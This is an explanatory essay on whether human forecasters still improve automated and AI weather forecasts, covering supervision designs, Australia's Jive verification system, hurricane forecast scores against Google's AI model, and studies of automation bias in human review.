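One of the company's forecasters complained that the chance of rain at a single place could go from 80% to 20% to 60% as new data came in. With a filter that kept the chance between 40% and 60%, customers would have seen 60%, 40% and 60%. The forecaster sets the limits once, and the software applies them to every later update until the filter expires. A person can therefore still exercise judgement before publication, provided they anticipate the problem.

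The company considered full automation but rejected it as "a bridge too far". Its meteorologists believed that people still improved the forecast for about the first 60 hours, especially for precipitation and for unusual or high-impact weather. They persuaded the company that a human role would probably remain viable for 10 to 20 years from 2015.

Temperature and precipitation forecasts improved in the first year. Rose and colleagues credit much of this to a new core forecasting system, so the scores don't isolate the effect of changing the forecasters' role. The company's June 2015 survey of its forecasters gives a better idea of how the design worked. One said that finishing the first 60 hours of the forecast for a third of the country now took about 30 minutes instead of up to two hours. One also admitted that it was hard to accept how little their editing had been improving the forecast.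 Several thought the system was working well overall.

The forecasters' main complaint was that their maps lagged behind the forecasts they were supervising. They could look up the live forecast for any single point, but the maps took 20 to 30 minutes to update, and by one account more than an hour. New guidance reached customers almost at once, so a bad forecast could be public for half an hour before anyone saw it on a map. One forecaster said finding errors by clicking on points could be like looking for a needle in a haystack. Another had heard that the system forecast winds of 10 to 20 mph at Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, while Tropical Storm Ana was making landfall. Forecasters also said the company discouraged or even forbade some corrections because they spoiled the look of the maps.

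Half an hour is longer than the St. Louis tornado lasted. The company could presumably fix slow maps, but the complaints show that a supervisor needs more than the authority to override. A supervisor who cannot see the current output across the whole area is nominally over the loop, but in practice the process is close to full automation.

Cliff Mass, an atmospheric scientist in Seattle, wanted the National Weather Service to adopt something similar. In *Reforming the National Weather Service, Part 1*, Mass (2018) argues that forecasters spend much of their time editing grids, generally without improving the forecast. Twenty years earlier, forecasters could add local detail to the coarse models, but he says the models now supply that detail. Editing also aims to perfect a single forecast, whereas Mass thinks the future lies in probabilities based on many model runs, and nobody can edit all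 of those.

Under Mass's proposal, software would do most of the daily forecasting, with people "supervising the forecasts and altering them when necessary". Forecasters would use the time saved for nowcasting (forecasting the next few hours), doing local research, finding faults in the software, and helping people use the forecasts. They would also have more time for extreme weather. Mass gives the example of California's wine country, where 44 people died in October 2017 in what he calls a highly predictable weather event, and he believes that better communication can prevent such losses. If he is right, time spent adjusting next week's dew points, even correctly, leaves less time for work that might save lives.

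Mass cites a comparison of forecasts one to three days ahead for Denver, Seattle and Washington, DC. The Weather Service did not make the top four in any city, and the private firms that did had largely taken people out of routine forecasting. But these firms also had better software for correcting and combining models, and could use any model they liked. Mass attributes their lead to the software, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of human editing. His figures for the National Blend are more relevant, and they agree with the early tests of it.

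Readers raised good objections in the comments. One agreed in theory but expected forecasters who rarely forecast to become complacent and miss the occasions when they were needed. That reader also asked whether Congress might use the change as a reason to cut staff. Another asked how the two methods compared on their largest errors, since Mass's figures were averages. This is probably the most serious objection, because Mass wants forecasters to step in on rare bad days, and an average can hide those days.

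A university instructor added that closer to 60% of students in recent forecasting contests had beaten the Weather Service, and suggested that it helped them to concentrate on a few places. If so, and if the students were not simply relying on better software, people can still forecast well when they have time. That would support Mass's complaint about how forecasters spend their hours, but weaken the idea that people have nothing left to add.

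### No person involved

Mass's prediction goes further than his proposal. He expects that with more sophisticated machine learning "the ability of humans to contribute directly to the forecast process will be over", perhaps around 2028. He does not say that agencies should then remove forecasters' power to intervene. But if people could add nothing to a routine forecast, supervising it would waste their time.

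Rose and colleagues mention that a few weather providers had already adopted full automation by 2015. The best argument for it is scale. A 4-km grid has roughly nine million squares on land, each with 384 hourly values, or about 3.5 billion temperatures in all. The Weather Company's forecasters routinely altered the forecast only in the United States and Europe, and mostly for the first 48 hours. They could have changed the forecast for an afternoon in Mongolia twelve days ahead, but they probably had little reason to. It seems more honest to label such a forecast automatic than supervised.

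One reader of Mass's article wanted to automate the routine daily forecast almost completely, arguing that forecasters often make it worse when they try to improve it. The reader still wanted people to concentrate on severe weather, the next twelve hours, and quantities that models handle badly, such as wind.

Written forecasts could also be candidates for automation. Bell reports in *The Met Office just taught AI to watch weather data* that the Met Office has tested AI on the Shipping Forecast, and that human meteorologists draft all of the agency's nearly 300 text products. But automating a draft is a much smaller step than automating its release, because a forecaster can still read the draft before it goes out.

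None of these writers argues for issuing severe weather warnings with no person involved. Mass wants forecasters to spend more time on dangerous weather, and Hogsett and Ramsdale want experts to keep making the decisions. A commenter on Mass's article comes closest, proposing that the Weather Service use AI for "the issuance of watches and warnings" from a few regional offices to save money. The commenter does not say whether a forecaster would still approve them.

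A reasonable person could hold the stronger view that tornado warnings should go out without human review. People in Clayton had at most seven minutes' notice, and an automatic warning might have given them more. Automation could also issue warnings when everyone in a forecast office is busy with another storm. Earthquake alerts go out automatically because human review would use up the few seconds of notice, but they respond to an earthquake that has already begun, whereas a forecaster often has to judge whether rotation on radar will become a tornado.

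### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to a comparison that fits on one line. Suppose that software gets a forecast seriously wrong with probability p, that a reviewer catches a fraction c of those errors, and that each error does harm H if it reaches the public. Review before publication then prevents an average harm of p × c × H per forecast. It also has two costs: the cost of delay, D, which applies to every forecast including the correct ones, and the average harm M that reviewers do by changing forecasts that were right. Review is worthwhile when

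p × c × H > D + M

If, for example, 2% of automatic warnings are seriously wrong and reviewers catch half of these, review improves one warning in a hundred but delays them all. Even if reviewers never make anything worse, review is worthwhile only if a serious error does more than 100 times as much harm as a delay. A ten-minute delay does very little harm when a hurricane is 36 hours away, so review is easily justified then, but it might not be when a tornado is seven minutes away.

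Whether editing makes a forecast more accurate depends mainly on p, c and M. Mass thinks forecasters rarely improve a routine forecast, while Hogsett says the Hurricane Center's official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. Both could be right, because they are describing different kinds of forecast.

The first two views depend on people catching errors. Ramsdale's forecaster might check only the areas the software flags, and The Weather Company's forecaster might be looking at a half-hour-old map. Supervision after publication avoids the delay, but an error keeps doing harm until someone corrects it, so a supervisor has to be quick as well as attentive.

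The formula leaves out who is responsible for mistakes. When a forecaster approves and signs a warning, as Kimble did in St. Louis, it is clear who made the decision. If a supervised system publishes a bad forecast, the fault could lie with the forecaster who did not intervene, the manager who gave that forecaster too large an area to watch, or whoever approved the system. With full automation there is no forecaster to blame, and responsibility falls on people who made their decisions months or years earlier. Someone could reasonably accept a slightly slower warning so that a person is accountable for it, though someone living in Clayton could just as reasonably refuse.

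## Whether human editing still improves forecasts

Review is worthwhile only if forecasters fix more errors in the guidance than they introduce. An agency can check this by keeping both the guidance and the published forecast, then scoring each against the weather that followed. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology has done this for routine forecasts, and the US National Hurricane Center has done it for hurricanes. Their results suggest that editing ordinary temperature forecasts often adds little and can make them worse. Forecasters still seem to improve temperature forecasts in extreme heat and forecasts of hurricane strength, but one AI model now predicts hurricane tracks more accurately than they do.

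### Choosing a fair opponent

How good forecasters look depends heavily on the opponent. Cangialosi and colleagues scored the Hurricane Center's track forecasts for the 2025 Atlantic season alongside a dozen kinds of guidance, using only the occasions when all of them were available. These are some of the mean errors, in nautical miles:

| | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
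| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| Google DeepMind ensemble mean | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| HCCA consensus | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 162.4 |
| European model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| US global model | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 135 | 103 | 59 |

HCCA combines several models, weights them by past performance and tries to correct their biases. Google's ensemble mean averages many runs of an AI model from slightly different starting conditions. The comparison leaves out the season's first two storms because the Google mean was not available for them, so the official errors differ slightly from the full-season figures.

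At 48 hours the forecasters' error was 38% smaller than the US global model's, 25% smaller than the European model's, and only 6% smaller than HCCA's. It was larger than the error of Google's model. An agency could therefore use accurate figures to argue for either keeping or removing its forecasters, depending on which model it compared them with.

The fair comparison is between the forecasters and whatever the agency would have published automatically, chosen before the season. A single raw model is too low a standard, because an agency that gave up editing would probably publish a calibrated blend instead. The best of a dozen models, picked after the season, is a little too high a standard, since some model will usually come out on top partly by luck. For 2025 the automatic forecast would probably have been something like HCCA. The forecasters were more accurate than HCCA at every range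 up to four days, though only barely at 12 and 24 hours, and less accurate at five days.

For American routine forecasts, the fair opponent is the National Blend, which is the one that the early tests used.

### What Australia learned from Jive

*The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Australian Bureau made this comparison part of its daily work. Jive began as a research project in 2015 and became an operational system in 2022. The Bureau's forecasters edit grids in the Graphical Forecast Editor, as American forecasters do, while software produces a second set, called AutoFcst, without their edits. Jive stores both, so the Bureau can compare its published forecasts with an automated alternative for the same place and time.

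Jive scores the forecasts mainly against readings from automatic weather stations. The developers preferred these to gridded analyses partly because forecasters said they would trust the results more. They excluded stations that represent their surroundings poorly, such as one on the edge of an exposed cliff. If either forecast is missing for a place and hour, Jive drops the other too.

The main measure is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and observation. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 4 degrees counts as much as sixteen errors of 1 degree. Loveday and colleagues also express improvements in lead days. A gain of one lead day means the forecast for three days ahead is now as good as the forecast for two days ahead used to be. Weather models have gained about one lead day per decade, so a gain of half a day from editing equals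 about five years of model improvement.

The clearest case of harm is from the Northern Territory's dry season of May to September 2016, when forecasters adjusted the automated temperatures and made them worse. They did not realise this because they had no access to the scores. Once they saw the results, they and their managers decided to leave the temperatures mostly alone, and in the following seasons the official forecasts gained more than a lead day at the shorter ranges. These forecasters were presumably conscientious and still did not notice the harm, which is a good reason not to rely on forecasters' own sense of whether they are helping.

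In other places, editing helped a great deal. In winter 2023, AutoFcst forecast winds that were too light over southwestern Western Australia. Investigators found that outside weather stations with wind gauges at non-standard heights had contaminated the calibration data. Forecasters raised the winds and gained roughly one to two lead days at the shorter ranges. AutoFcst also gave too low a chance of rain. Forecasters used Jive to find the best settings for a recalibration tool in each area, and applying the tool gained another half to one lead day.

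Both of these gains came from repeatedly applying a known correction, which software can also do. The Bureau has already automated a similar correction. Its forecasters were much better than AutoFcst at predicting wind on high mountain peaks, so Jive's developers interviewed them about their methods, wrote similar methods into software, and tested it on forecasts from the summer of 2017–18. The new version beat the old automated forecasts. It also beat the official forecasts for days 5 to 7, which Loveday and colleagues take as evidence for automating the correction rather than relying on forecasters to make it at every lead time.

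In the mountain case, forecasters supplied knowledge that the software lacked, but once the Bureau had captured that knowledge, they had little reason to keep redrawing the same winds by hand. An agency still needs people who know how wind behaves on a mountain and notice when the software is wrong, but it may not need all of them to edit grids on every shift.

Forecasts of extreme heat are harder to hand over to automation. Forecasters across Australia came to rely on automated temperature forecasts but kept adjusting them in extreme heat because they believed the edits helped. The usual accuracy scores showed almost no difference between the edited and automated forecasts, but those scores were averages over a whole summer. Suppose that editing adds 0.1 degrees to the error on each of 99 ordinary days and removes 6 degrees from the error on one dangerously hot day. The average error over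 the 100 days rises by about 0.04 degrees, so a manager who saw only the average would stop the editing.

The Bureau uses a score that includes every day but measures performance only at temperatures above a threshold, here each station's 97th percentile. A day that was forecast to be mild and was mild adds nothing to the score, but a false prediction of extreme heat counts against the forecaster. If only the days that turned out extremely hot were scored, a forecaster could do very well by predicting extreme heat every day.

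By this measure, forecasters substantially improved the automated maximum temperatures during the "Black Summer" of 2019–20. They gained about one day of lead time at the shorter ranges, and the improvement was statistically significant for one to three days ahead. This partly answers one of Mass's readers, who had asked how people and software compared on their largest errors. The result covers only maximum temperatures in one exceptional summer, but it is what defenders of human judgement would have predicted.

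Some of the apparent disagreement between forecasters and software arose because they were predicting different quantities, not from a difference in skill. For years the automated wind forecasts gave a middle value at each hour, while forecasters predicted something closer to the peak within the hour, which was more useful for wind warnings and fire danger. Either could look worse, depending on the observations used for comparison. The Bureau defined two separate forecasts and fitted a simple equation to calculate the peak wind from the hourly one. In a test on spring 2019, the equation predicted the peak better than both the official and the old automated forecasts.

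In response to Jive, the Bureau kept human editing but cut it back where the scores showed no benefit. It also improved the software where forecasters were outperforming it, and gave forecasters daily displays of recent errors. Loveday and colleagues report that forecasts became more consistent across the country and more accurate in many situations, and that forecasters had more time to advise people making decisions. By February 2024, more than 500 staff, about a quarter of the workforce, had used Jive's tools to run their own analyses.

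Many of the people who wrote the paper work at the Bureau, and it presents selected examples rather than a count of how often editing helped or hurt. But the examples include failures by both forecasters and software, which makes the account more believable. Jive had so far evaluated only heatwave warnings, and the Bureau had not yet developed its automated alternatives to human warnings. The Australian results therefore support editing routine grids less but provide very little evidence about automating warnings.

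### Hurricane tracks

Google's model had track errors 4% smaller than the Center's at 12 hours and 15% to 18% smaller from 24 to 72 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues write that the model "slightly outperformed" the Center's forecasts over this period, which understates the difference from 24 hours onward. For comparison, the official errors for the whole 2025 season were 5% to 14% below their average for the previous five years. The model and the forecasters were about equally accurate at four days, and the forecasters were slightly more accurate at five.

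In the eastern Pacific the pattern was nearly the reverse. Forecasters and the model had about equal errors up to 36 hours, but the model's error was 27% smaller at four days and 22% smaller at five. These results are weak evidence for a general difference between short-range and long-range forecasts, because the Center issues a forecast every six hours and one difficult storm can produce many similar errors in a row. The 170 Atlantic forecasts at 24 hours came from only about eleven named storms, so they amount to far fewer than 170 independent tests.

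Results for 2026 are preliminary because the Center makes its final assessment against storm positions that it revises later. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compiled figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. In those figures, Google's model outperformed the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The model was still ahead in the figures Lowry published on 16 October in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026).

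The Atlantic contributed little to that lead. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms there, of which only Isaias became a hurricane, while the Pacific had a record number of storms. But after a second season of similar results, luck is unlikely to explain the lead. Google's model had also become a fair comparison by 2026, because forecasters knew before the season how well it had done in 2025. So far, its track forecasts have been more accurate than theirs.

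The people who score the forecasts have some ties to Google. The bibliography of *TCBench* (2026), a test suite for hurricane forecasts, lists a *Nature* article on Google's model that Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez co-wrote. This probably matters little when the score is an average distance between two points on a map, and the Center's staff have no obvious reason to make their own forecasts look worse. An outside check would still be useful.

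### Hurricane strength

Forecasters have done better with a hurricane's intensity, measured by its highest sustained wind. In the Atlantic in 2025, the average errors of the official forecasts and Google's model were within about one knot of each other up to four days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters beat Google's model at every range, though a specialised hurricane model beat them at four and five days. In Franklin's preliminary 2026 figures, the forecasters and Google's model were about equally accurate, and HCCA, the calibrated combination, was again the most accurate.

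The most dangerous cases involve rapid intensification, an increase of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. People who went to bed expecting a weak hurricane may wake to a major one, with little time left to evacuate. The Center recorded 23 such episodes in the Atlantic in 2025. It scores these forecasts with the critical success index:

critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The index leaves out the many occasions when nobody forecast rapid intensification and none occurred. Of the two imaginary tornado offices described earlier, the cautious one would score 30/85, or 35%, and the eager one 36/184, or 20%. The index counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and few people living on a hurricane coast would agree.

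For storms that intensified rapidly between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts had a higher probability of detection and a higher critical success index than the guidance in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. This is the best evidence that the Center's forecasters still improve on models when accuracy matters most. However, the result pools three seasons, and the Center used AI models only in the last, so it mostly shows that forecasters were better than the older guidance.

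They also missed some badly. Hurricane Erick strengthened much more than they had forecast before striking southern Mexico on 19 June 2025. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) quotes Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, as saying that the Center began using AI models late that month, so the forecasters did not have them for Erick. Forecast errors were also large as Humberto strengthened in the Atlantic, and Jerry did not strengthen as predicted.

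### Forecasters had seen the model's output

In all of these results, the forecasters could see the model guidance before issuing their own forecasts, so the results don't compare people and machines working independently. For example, Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* shows that the official forecasts of Hurricane Melissa's strength had smaller errors than all the intensity guidance up to four days ahead. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a tropical storm with 40-knot winds, the Center forecast that it would be a 125-knot hurricane over western Jamaica. It made landfall there with 160-knot winds.

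The forecasters beat Google's model partly through their own judgement, but they also had the model's help. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that forecasters credited it with raising their confidence that Melissa would strengthen rapidly. Their score measures how well they forecast with the guidance they had, and cannot show how they would have done without it.

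Isaias, in October 2026, makes the forecasters' contribution even harder to separate from the model's. Three days before landfall, traditional models predicted that the storm would head towards Louisiana or Mississippi, while Google's predicted Florida. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the Center's forecasters closely matched their predictions to Google's model. The storm hit near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. The forecasters deserve credit for choosing the right guidance, but a rule of following last year's best model would have led to the same choice.

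That rule would not always have worked. In Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026), the Center's director, Michael Brennan, says that Google's model did poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific, and that the official forecasts of Isaias's strength were 20% to 40% more accurate than Google's. With Isaias, forecasters seem to have followed the model's track while improving on its forecasts of the storm's strength, which is roughly what one would want from an expert. But Isaias was only one storm, and Brennan was describing his own agency's performance.

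Separating the forecaster's contribution from the model's would take three forecasts for each storm: the model's, one from a forecaster who had seen the model's forecast, and one from a forecaster who had not. Only the first two exist. Someone would have to produce the third purely as an experiment, because a forecast made without the best guidance would not be useful to the public.

The 2025 track results may understate what forecasters can do with an AI model once they are used to it. Some AI models did not always arrive in time for routine use that season, and forecasters had no long record by which to judge how far to trust Google's, which Franklin called "a more difficult tool to use" than the European and US models. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because forecasters still trailed Google's model on track in 2026, after a season's experience with it. The comparison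 is also getting harder to interpret, because the Center added Google's model to some of its consensus aids in 2026, Brown told The Straits Times. A forecaster who prefers such a consensus to Google's model may still be relying on that model.

Forecasters also aim for consistency, not only accuracy. Individual models can jump from one run to the next, and an official forecast that moved an evacuation zone back and forth every six hours would be hard to act on. Forecasters therefore change the track gradually until they are confident that a shift is real. The Center accepts some loss of accuracy in exchange for this consistency, according to Local 10. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had the smaller average track error but jumped around erratically at first. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

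Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official Atlantic track forecasts for 2023–25 were about as accurate as one of the simpler consensus aids at four and five days, and more consistent. Consistency is useful, but it doesn't necessarily require a person. Software could average each new forecast with the previous one, and a fair test would then compare forecasters with that smoothed consensus. It is harder to recognize when the storm really has changed course and the smoothing should stop, and forecasters' experience may help with that.

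Forecasters' writing is another place to look for human expertise. The Hurricane Center publishes a technical discussion with its forecasts, and *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) tested whether that text helps predict changes in a storm's strength. It covered 637 Atlantic and eastern Pacific storms from 2002 to 2023, with forecasts from 24 to 120 hours ahead. The researchers fitted models to the text, to 13 standard measures of a hurricane's surroundings plus wind data, and to combinations of these.

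The forecasters' discussions added useful information to the numerical data. For 24-hour forecasts, a model given only the discussions did about as well as one given the 13 measures, and words such as "weaken" and "eyewall" were important to its predictions. But the forecasters may have been describing aircraft observations, or other models that the comparison left out, rather than adding their own judgement. They cited Google's model for Melissa, for example. A harder test would check whether the text still helped when added to all the guidance on the forecaster's screen.

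### Weather without precedent

Record-breaking events should be the hardest test for AI models. Sebastian Engelke of the University of Geneva and his co-authors tested this in a study published in *Science Advances* in April 2026. The Guardian reports that they found AI models still "underperform" on extreme events and have trouble simulating record-breaking ones, tending to predict something closer to past events. Physics-based models do not have this problem, because they calculate what present conditions will produce, even if nothing similar has happened before.

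This is a serious concern for an agency that wants to publish AI output unedited, because a model could score better than its rivals all year and then underestimate a record-breaking heatwave. The Guardian also quotes forensic meteorologist Chris Gloninger as saying that conventional models outperformed AI models on the historic blizzard that hit the northeastern United States in February 2026.

However, the study compared two kinds of model and did not test forecasters. An agency could respond by automatically publishing a physics-based or blended forecast whenever conditions approached a record. The argument for involving a forecaster is that someone has to recognise when the weather is outside the range of the AI model's training data and decide what to trust instead. The Australian heat results make it plausible that forecasters can do this, although those forecasters were improving on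 an automated forecast built mostly from conventional models, not an AI model.

Melissa's winds at landfall tied the Atlantic record, yet Google's model helped forecasters see the strengthening coming. Perhaps the model had already learned from comparable storms in other oceans. AI models also differ greatly from one another. Local 10 reports that the European AI model predicted hurricane tracks very well in 2025 but was worse at predicting strength than a simple baseline. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that, in tests on the 2025 storms, cut the intensity error of its single-run version to about a third. As with the Australian mountain winds, software could correct a systematic error once people had found it.

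### The records that would settle it

Much of this uncertainty comes from missing records. To learn what editing does, an agency needs to keep the guidance as it stood when the forecaster opened it, the forecast it then published, and a log of any changes. The log should show whether the forecaster checked an unchanged grid or never opened it. The agency could then score both versions for the same places and hours against the same observations. It should score dangerous events separately, with thresholds fixed in advance so that nobody can choose ones that favour either version.

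For years, the US Weather Service has had much of the data needed to evaluate its forecasters' edits. The 2017 abstract *Verification of the National Blend of Models* describes an agency laboratory that routinely compared the official forecast grids with the Blend and other guidance, across the grid and at weather stations. Matching those scores with the editing records would show whether the local offices that edit most are improving their forecasts or repeating the Northern Territory's mistake.

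Even a perfect archive would accumulate important events slowly. The 2025 Atlantic season was busy, with 23 episodes of rapid intensification, but a firm answer may require several years of such episodes. By then the agency will have replaced the guidance. It can run a new model on old storms, as the Australian Bureau did with its mountain winds, but it cannot find out what forecasters in 2025 would have done with the 2028 model. Forecasters could instead work through disguised past cases, though they are most likely to recognise the most dangerous storms.

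An experiment would be easier for low-stakes forecasts. Each day, an agency could publish unedited temperature forecasts for the next week in a randomly chosen half of its areas, while forecasters edited the rest as usual. If the edited forecasts were no more accurate, the agency could reasonably stop editing these forecasts.

The Weather Service would learn most from such an experiment if it ran it before extending its national process to days 0 to 3. For days 4 to 7, the official forecast is already the Blend with minor edits, so the two will now score almost the same even if forecasters could improve on the Blend. Readers could easily mistake those similar scores for proof that forecasters have nothing to add.

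## Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

The Australian and American scores measure the overall effect of editing, but not the share of the software's serious errors that forecasters caught. An agency that relies on a person to stop a bad forecast needs to know that share, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is high.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, as when a forecaster overlooks a storm that no software flagged. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong output even though other information contradicts it. A forecaster who had published the National Blend's 40-knot winds for Hurricane Melissa would have made a commission error.

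Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 of these events in all.

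Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. It stayed silent for six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. The average results were:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the aid was right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
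| Events missed when the aid was silent (6 events) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed (6 events) | 3.9 | none given |
| Correct responses overall (100 events) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid noticed about 59% of the events it missed and resisted only 35% of its wrong instructions. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, while 23% followed all six. On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed it when the gauges on the same screen contradicted it, so warning forecasters that a model can be wrong is probably not enough.

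In the 1999 article, the students with the aid gave five more correct responses over all 100 events than the students without it. According to the abstract, people without the aid did better, which is true of the events the aid got wrong but not of the total. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how much worse its errors are than the ordinary lapses it prevents.

Forecasters might do better than students who had ten minutes of practice and nothing at stake, or worse, because their guidance is seldom so plainly wrong and they have no gauge that is always right. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but this comparison was after the fact, so careful pilots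 may simply feel more accountable. The study gives little support to the idea that adding a signature line will make someone check.

### Attention, time and practice

A reviewer who doesn't trust the machine can still miss its errors because other work takes up their attention. The students in Skitka's experiment had to keep the joystick on target continuously, and a forecaster may be answering a call from an emergency manager when a bad grid goes out. The aid did not seem to free the students' attention for other work. Those who had it tracked the target no better than those who did not, and both groups found the task equally difficult.

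Time pressure makes reviewers more likely to miss mistakes. Suppose software redraws the danger area around each storm every two minutes, and a forecaster needs one minute to check an area. With five storms, a full round takes five minutes, and by then the software has redrawn the first area twice. The forecaster is still approving areas, but most have changed since anyone looked. An office could add staff or give each person fewer storms, but this is harder when storms arrive together, as they often do.

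Forecasters' loss of practice is slower and harder to measure. Stuart and colleagues wrote in a 2006 article that experience in diagnosing the weather matters most when dangerous weather is imminent. A forecaster who spends ten years approving forecast grids could gain more experience in using the software than in diagnosing the weather.

The meteorologist Mike Smith goes further in *A Posting For Meteorologists* (Mike Smith Enterprises, 2024), arguing that people cannot overrule faulty automation when they have "little or no experience doing so." He compares forecasters to the pilot of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. By Smith's account, the pilot had never tried to land a Boeing 777 by hand. Smith also quotes a Weather Service meteorologist who complained that managers pushed, and sometimes forced, forecasters to use the National Blend with little or no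 intervention.

Smith believes that poor training was one reason the Weather Service missed a damaging tornado in Scotts Valley, California, in December 2024. AccuWeather, a private company that trains its forecasters differently, warned its clients there 16 minutes ahead. This is weak evidence for his claim, because it is only one storm and forecasters base tornado warnings largely on radar, so editing more temperature grids might not have helped.

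Still, the basic argument is hard to dismiss. An agency that keeps people mainly for the rare day when the software fails needs them to be skilled on that day, and routine approval seems unlikely to give them that skill.

### Who controlled the storm areas

*Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of how forecasters share work with software. The study ran for three weeks a year from 2014 to 2017 at NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed, where forecasters try experimental tools on live storms and on past storms replayed at their original speed. It had 30 forecaster participants, counting three who returned for a second round. From 2015, emergency managers also made simulated decisions from the forecasts.

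The main software, ProbSevere, combined radar, satellite and model data. It drew an area around each storm, updated it about every two minutes, and estimated the chance that the storm would produce severe weather. A forecaster could draw everything by hand or leave the whole forecast to the software. The forecaster could also draw the hazard area and leave something else, such as the storm's motion, to the software, or leave the area to the software and change other parts of the forecast.

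In 2015 the forecasters made about 60% of these forecasts by hand. In 2016, after the researchers added a checkbox for handing over control of the forecast area, the software controlled the area in more than 80% of forecasts. The split was a little more even in 2017, but the software still controlled most areas. Karstens and colleagues attribute these shifts to changes in the tools, because the underlying guidance had changed little. Forecasters' reliance on automation may therefore depend as much on the design of their tools as on their view of the guidance.

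Tornadoes were an exception. In 2015 the software marked so many possible tornado areas that forecasters deleted them and started again, and they recommended that people keep drawing these areas. They generally preferred to leave weak storms to the software and take full control of the most dangerous ones. The researchers built this preference into the 2016 system, in which the software could assign an advisory to a storm by default but only a forecaster could upgrade it to a warning.

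When forecasters worked on a forecast with the software, they rewrote its text and changed its predicted trend in probability more than 80% of the time. They changed the storm's speed and direction 40% to 50% of the time, but the area only 10% to 20% of the time. These choices seem to have suited their audience, since all six emergency managers in the 2017 round gave the written discussion the maximum score for importance and ranked the probabilities much lower.

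The low figure for areas could mean that the software drew good areas or that the forecasters accepted mediocre ones. Early on, a design fault also meant that the software sometimes did not save a forecaster's changes to an automated area when the forecast was issued. Anyone who counted overrides from the issued forecasts would have mistaken these disagreements for agreement.

The automation was meant to reduce forecasters' work, but it also created some. When storms merged or split, the software could lose track of them, and the forecaster then had to decide which new area continued the old one. Forecasters could manage this when there were a few separate storms, but in some events it happened so often that keeping the areas coherent became an additional job.

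### How the combined forecasts scored

Karstens and colleagues mostly report what forecasters did and how long it took, not whether the forecasters' changes improved the forecasts. *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Forecasting Methodology for Severe Convective Weather* (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2015) found that, in the first round, the automated guidance had the potential to produce more reliable probabilities and smaller false-alarm areas than the human forecasts, but scored worse on other measures.

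Scores from the archived storms in the 2017 round suggest that editing helped slightly. About 75% of the warning areas forecasters issued contained a report of severe weather at the time it occurred, compared with about 70% of the same areas without the edits. The edited areas did better at lead times over 35 minutes, while the unedited ones caught slightly more at lead times of 20 to 30 minutes.

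This comparison leaves out what may be the forecasters' most useful contribution, which is picking out the right storms before they change any outlines. Both figures cover only storms for which a forecaster had decided to issue something, so the "automated" version also benefits from that decision. In the spring of 2015, fewer than 1% of the areas the software drew belonged to a storm that produced a severe-weather report.

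*Do Forecasters Add Value to Machine Learning Algorithms of Cloud-to-Ground Lightning?*, a student paper by Gregg, Calhoun and Meyer, two of them researchers at the testbed, comes closer to a full comparison. Nine forecasters worked through the same two hours of storms in Florida as Hurricane Hermine approached in September 2016. They could keep, change or delete the software's lightning areas, or draw new ones. All nine detected a larger share of the lightning strikes than the software alone and had fewer false alarms.

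These results are encouraging, particularly since the weather was unusual. But the scoring counted an area as correct if it contained at least one strike, so forecasters could have improved both results by drawing larger areas. The experiment also covered only one event, and the forecasters found the task tedious. They may have been more careful during a two-hour experiment than they would be doing the same work every summer night.

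### When forecasters trust guidance

Forecasters also reject good guidance, as Kramar's office in Pittsburgh did before the tornadoes of May 2024. Karstens and colleagues cite earlier research that traces forecasters' distrust of algorithms to false detections, a sense of competing with them, and concern that people will use algorithms instead of basic analysis. Forecasters who issue warnings have traditionally used such software as a safety net that prompts them to look again at a storm.

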